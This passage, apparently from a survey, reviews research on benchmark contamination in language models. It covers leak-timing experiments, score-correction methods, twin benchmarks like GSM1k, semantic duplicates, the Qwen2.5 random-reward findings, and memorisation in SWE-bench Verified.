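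The effect of leaked test data also depends on when in training the model sees it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data included planted test items and other texts. When the items appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised them more than when the same amount was spread over the whole run.

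### Larger models and post-training

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far larger than the models in these experiments. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, but developers also train them on more data, which dilutes a leak. The Hubble models, with up to 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, show both effects. Scores on some benchmarks rose after a single copy was included in the smaller, 100-billion-token corpus. This result is uncertain because *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a reanalysis of these models, found that differences in difficulty between the groups of items could be about as large as the effect of four copies.

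OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget a leak, the same as the ratio of their sizes. If this pattern continues, heavily overtrained frontier models should forget a few early copies. But nobody has published an experiment that deliberately leaks test data at that scale, and developers can leak far more than a few copies. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduces 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, with their reference solutions.

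Forgetting during pretraining may also be less complete than it looks. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. They inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP (a set of Python exercises) test sets into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones.

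They then gave both groups the same clean post-training. The contaminated models' advantage reappeared, exceeding 2 points in nearly every case and reaching about 4. After fine-tuning on example solutions, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so part of their gain reflected useful learning.

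The evidence for this revival is suggestive but weak. The GSM8K test set is small enough that chance alone can produce a difference of almost 4 points between two models with mid-range scores and independent errors. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary. But the advantage went in the same direction across models and tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

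Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the MATH training split raised the test loss of models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set. The small models seem to have lost some memorised solutions as they learned from new examples. This is consistent with the revival that Kocyigit and Yildirim reported, since they studied only five copies and measured the gap to a clean model.

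### Leaking facts that no model could work out

On an ordinary benchmark, a model may get a leaked question right through ability, memory or both. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removes ability from the comparison by using 2,048 programming tasks that each depend on a private fact. For example, a task might ask for all records above a threshold but give only a code for the threshold and four possible values, with nothing to indicate which is correct. A program then runs with the value the model chose and must produce the right output on hidden test data.

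For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model. Adapter A learned the facts for half of the tasks and adapter B those for the other half. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its fact and one that had not, and differences in difficulty cancel out. The accuracies are in percent and the gains in points:

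| Model and language | Fact not seen | Fact seen | Gain | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Without the fact, the models were guessing among four options. The gains are modest given that each fact appeared 32 times in each of two formats. The gains barely changed when Singh reworded the tasks, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' models failed on reworded problems.

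The difference probably comes from what the models had to remember. In *LeakScale*, the code and its correct value stay the same in every version, so a model that has linked the two can ignore the rest of the text. A memorised MATH solution is a long sequence that depends on the wording of the problem, and changing the numbers also changes the answer. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget unique strings, such as these codes, at a different rate from benchmark questions. Singh's leak also took place during fine-tuning, with no further pretraining to dilute it. The experiment shows that a leak can raise scores on reworded tests, but its figures are a poor guide to how much a leak inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks.

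When an ordinary benchmark leaks, part of the score gain usually depends on the wording of the questions. In controlled tests for *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), fine-tuning on leaked test questions widened the gap between scores on original and paraphrased questions by about 19 points on average.

### Correcting the score

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items leaked, and a model answers 95% of these correctly but only 60% of the rest. Its score is

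0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%.

Dropping the leaked items gives the correct score only if the model would have done equally well on them and on the rest of the test without the leak. Suppose 30% of the items leaked, and a model answers 95% of those and 60% of the rest correctly, for an overall score of 70.5%. Dropping the leaked items gives 60%. If the model would also have answered 60% of the leaked items correctly without the leak, its true score is 60% and the leak added 10.5 points. If the leaked items were harder and it would have answered only 40% of them correctly, its true score is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54%, so the corrected score is 6 points too high. If they were easier and it would have answered 80% correctly, its true score is 66%, so the corrected score is 6 points too low.

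A cruder method, the "Anti-Hack" score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, keeps the leaked items and marks them all wrong. In the example this gives 42%, which is a lower bound on the true score because it assumes the model could not have answered any leaked item correctly without having seen it.

A better correction needs estimates of two probabilities for each item, the probability *p* that it leaked and the probability *c* that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant some test items in the training data in known numbers and keep others out. The developer can then compare a detector's scores on the two groups and convert the scores into estimates of *p*. To estimate *c*, Wei and colleagues use a second language model's confidence in the correct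 answer as a guide to the item's difficulty.

They compare four ways of calculating the score, where *y* is 1 if the model answered an item correctly and 0 if it did not:

- no correction, which is the average of *y*;
- dropping, which gives each item the weight 1 − *p*, so that likely leaks count for little;
- imputation, which ignores the model's answers and averages *c*;
- a combined estimate, the average of *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, which trusts the model's answer on items that are probably clean and uses the prediction for the others.

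If both estimates were perfect, the combined method would give the true 54% in the example with harder leaked items.

The Hubble pairs make it possible to check the corrections, because the clean model of each pair provides the score that the contaminated one should have had. Wei and colleagues repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked, using the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. The typical errors on MMLU, in percentage points, were:

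| Method | Random items, 1 copy | Random items, 16 copies | Random items, 64 or 256 copies | Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | Hard items, 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Dropping | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When random items were heavily leaked, the combined method cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. When the leaked items were unusually easy, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, and every correction made the score less accurate. When they were unusually hard, even the best method was off by more than 10 points. A developer who doesn't know which kind of item leaked therefore can't be sure that a correction will help. Single leaked copies were almost impossible to detect item by item, but they distorted the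 score only slightly.

For the simplest correction, ten planted items were enough to calibrate the estimate of *p*, and Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as benchmark items. The estimate of *c* needed several hundred planted items. Only a model's developer can plant items, and must do so before or during training. Wei and colleagues tested the method only on exact copies, so its accuracy on paraphrased leaks is unknown.

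## How far are the published scores of real models inflated?

Only developers can search their own training data, so most estimates of inflation for leading models come from them. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each test item, searched for them in the training data, and concluded that contamination had little effect on the results. In its Llama 3 report, Meta estimated large gains from contamination on some benchmarks and little or none on others. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) argued that many developers had underestimated the effect because their searches missed leaked items or flagged harmless ones.

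### Judging an overlap search by its effect

Developers have used very different rules for how much overlap makes an item contaminated. Singh and colleagues proposed choosing the rule by how well it flags the items on which models have an unfair advantage. Their method, ConTAM, uses an overlap measure to score each item from 0 to 1, depending on how much of it appears in the training data. A threshold then divides the items into contaminated and clean. As in OpenAI's check of GPT-3, the estimated gain from contamination is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean items. For each model and benchmark, the researchers choose the threshold at which this gain is largest relative to its standard error.

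They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search: four Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. The best of four overlap measures counted only the longest matching passage in each item and ignored fragments scattered over other documents. With it, they found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three. Searching for longer sequences missed many items that seemed to affect scores. On PIQA, 67.9% of the items shared a sequence of eight tokens with the Llama 1 data, but only 33.8% shared one of ten.

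The estimated gains for Llama 1 65B were about 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The estimated gains for the Pythia models, which are smaller, ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Three benchmarks showed no significant gain for any model, although the search flagged up to about half of the items in two of them.

Larger models gained more from the same overlap in about half the cases. On GSM8K and MATH, the Llama models gained but the Pythia models did not, even though Pythia's training data also contained matching text. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the larger Llama models gained less than the smaller ones, probably because they could already answer most of the questions.

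The estimates compare scores on different items, and the flagged items may have been easier to begin with. Dropping leaked items from a score has the same weakness. Choosing the measure and threshold that show the clearest gain also favours high estimates. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which compare the probabilities of complete answers, a common phrase in the right answer can raise its probability without any leak. The search cannot find paraphrased leaks, which lowers the estimates. Singh and colleagues call their analysis correlational and say that only retraining without the flagged text would settle the matter. Llama 1 65B trained on only about 22 tokens per parameter, so it had less opportunity to forget leaked items than today's overtrained models.

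### Fresh twin tests

Another approach is to write a new benchmark that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. They paid people to write new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote new ones that took that many steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which they disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 problems became GSM1k, which the team kept private.

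Three checks suggested that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. Annotators shown one GSM1k problem and four GSM8K problems picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have been trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both, though neither model was good at arithmetic.

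The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family scored lower on the new problems, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Consistency within families matters because one model's gap can easily be chance. For a model that gets about 80% right, random variation alone can produce a 3-point difference between two tests of this size.

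Models that gave GSM8K problems a higher probability also tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of partial memorisation. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, since several models did not follow the trend. Developers may also have tuned their models towards GSM8K in other ways, such as by choosing the version that scored best on it.

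The scores of the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, barely dropped on the new problems. Either their developers had filtered the training data better, or the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with large gaps could solve problems they had not seen, as Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new ones.

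A small gap between a strong model's scores on GSM8K and on unseen problems is therefore weak evidence about whether GSM8K leaked. But a leak can't have added much to the score, because the best models, which exceeded 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, could do almost as well on problems they had never seen.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of the model, compares scores on original and rewritten items from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic found that most of the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data. Staff rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all scored higher on the rewritten items than on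 the originals.

This is good evidence that memorised answers did not inflate the scores by a large amount, but 100 items are too few to rule out an effect of several points. Where Anthropic kept the chart and changed only the question, familiarity with the chart could also have helped the model on both versions.

Some benchmarks don't allow such a comparison. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, because many of the images were in the training data and few questions had an obvious equivalent. For BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, Anthropic ran the model without web access or extended reasoning, and it still got 24.0% right. Some of those answers came from long deductions, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper bound on memorisation. The published score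 with web access was 86.9%.

### Private benchmarks also saturate

If leaks were the main reason why benchmarks stop being useful, benchmarks with secret test sets should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the scores of the best models can no longer be told apart. They measured it as

S = exp(−R²),

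where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. S is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. On 29 of the benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have missed even a large difference between private and public ones. Saturation is also a poor measure of leakage. Models that improve without leaked test data will saturate a private benchmark too. A leak that raises the top five scores equally leaves the gap between them almost unchanged, while a leak into one model's training data can widen the gap and make the benchmark look less saturated. The study supports the conclusion that benchmarks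 can saturate without a leak, but it doesn't measure how many points leaks add to public scores.

Benchmark age and the number of test items predicted saturation more consistently, although the average rise in saturation with age was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for any fixed test, even without access to its items.

### Training on similar problems

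A twin test reveals only a model's advantage on the original items. If training on problems like those in GSM8K raises scores on GSM8K and GSM1k equally, the gap between them stays at zero. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this shared kind of advantage in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* by looking for semantic duplicates, which are training texts with the same content as a test item in different words.

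Researchers searched for duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, which are public, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data. An embedding model turned each training text and test item into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For each test item, a language model then read the 100 training texts with the most similar lists and judged which were duplicates.

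Every problem in MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 77.5% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The MBPP result is unsurprising, because the exercises are so simple that any large collection of code will contain equivalents. The judging model could also count a text as a duplicate if it covered only part of the problem, or more than the problem. But the researchers searched so little of the pretraining data that they must have missed many duplicates.

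Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The model's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training. The researchers attribute the rise to the copies, although reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning in general.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of a benchmark, using either exact copies or semantic duplicates with worked solutions, and tested it on both halves. The third benchmark, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries that a program generates from a logical outline, and the search had found no duplicates of it. The accuracies, in percent, were:

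| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Duplicates, seen half | Duplicates, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

(The duplicates are the most elaborate of three kinds for MuSR, and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.)

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had not seen as on those it had. Memory of particular items can't explain that, so the model must have learned how to solve this type of puzzle, perhaps partly by imitating the worked solutions, which came from stronger models. But its score on True Detective, another benchmark of detective stories, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's kind of problem without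 getting better at reasoning. MBPP fits this description less well, because training on its semantic duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

In a further experiment, they mixed 500 duplicates of MuSR items into 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the seen half and 54.4% on the unseen half, compared with 50.0% after training on clean examples only. Qwen3 gained a similar amount on the seen half but did not improve on the unseen half. The share of duplicates, which the researchers call realistic, came from MBPP, where duplicates are unusually common. The duplicates also appeared in a short final round of training, with no later training to dilute them.

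Spiesberger and colleagues infer that scores have risen recently partly because larger training sets contain more problems resembling the benchmarks. They consider the rise weaker evidence of progress in general reasoning than it appears, but say it is not illusory.

One reply, which they discuss themselves, is that developers may not need models to generalise far. A model that handles familiar kinds of problems is useful if its training data cover most of the tasks people want done. A model that has learned to write short Python functions from thousands of examples can really write them, so it would be odd to count that as inflation. This reply has less force when someone uses a score on logic puzzles to predict how a model will handle an unfamiliar task. Whether the gain on unseen items is inflation therefore depends on what the score is supposed to predict.

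### Qwen2.5 and the faulty rewards

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. In 2025 several teams reported that reinforcement learning made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered whether Qwen2.5 was so good at mathematics that almost any training would bring its ability out, or whether it had memorised the test problems.

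Researchers first gave models the opening 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right final answer to 53.6%, without having seen the full question. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On problems from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly. A model can sometimes complete a problem it hasn't memorized because the ending is predictable, but that is unlikely to explain so many exact completions on MATH-500.

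Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on problems that could not have leaked. They used a program to generate random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and kept 300 for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Since Qwen2.5 was still good at arithmetic but no longer benefited from faulty rewards, Wu and colleagues concluded that memorisation explained the earlier gains.

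They attribute the way a random reward can help to the training algorithm, which limits how far each update may change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6 before the limit takes effect. A token at 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs that were already very likely, including memorised answers.

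But a model can also be confident in an answer because it can solve the problem, and random rewards would strengthen that answer too. Leakage was also not the only difference between the clean test and MATH-500. The clean test used bare arithmetic instead of competition problems and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. New competition problems would have made a closer comparison. The chat format used in training had also lowered the model's starting score on MATH-500, so part of the improvement came from adapting to the format rather than from memory or mathematical skill.

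The leak is well supported, but the claim that it explains the whole effect of faulty rewards is less certain. Either way, a training method that raises scores only for Qwen2.5 and only on old benchmarks may not have taught the model anything.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests that accompanied the original human fix. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026): defective tests, which lower scores, and leaked solutions, which raise them.

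Defective tests lower scores. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the tasks reviewed, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults. These percentages apply to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them.

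To test for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the solution as it asked, so OpenAI used a second model to check that it had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the exact code of a fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the changed lines of another along with a programmer's comment. This shows that models from three companies had trained on at least some of the solutions. But OpenAI published only a few examples and no overall rate, so the audit does not show how many points the leak added.

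In an earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models tried to reproduce the original code from SWE-bench Verified and other coding benchmarks. Up to 35% of their five-word sequences matched the original on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 18% elsewhere. Given only the description of a problem, the best models named the faulty file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and up to 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. The 53% shows how often models can guess the right file without having seen the task. Some of the difference may come from familiarity with famous projects, which appear all over the web, rather than from having seen the tasks.

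The two defects also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that would reject every other correct solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the task did not mention. Two months after the audit, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had called flawed. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the missing details from the style of the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

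Anthropic tested the first possibility by having a model rate how likely each solution was to have been memorised and dropping every task on which any compared model's solution looked memorised. At its main setting, the filter removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Before filtering, the lead was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version for which OpenAI's questioning had found much less recall, and none of a complete fix.

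Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement between the models. The filter is less informative about the 93.9% score itself. It detects copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that has memorised only the name of a required function. Any inflation that both models share also cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference doesn't show it.
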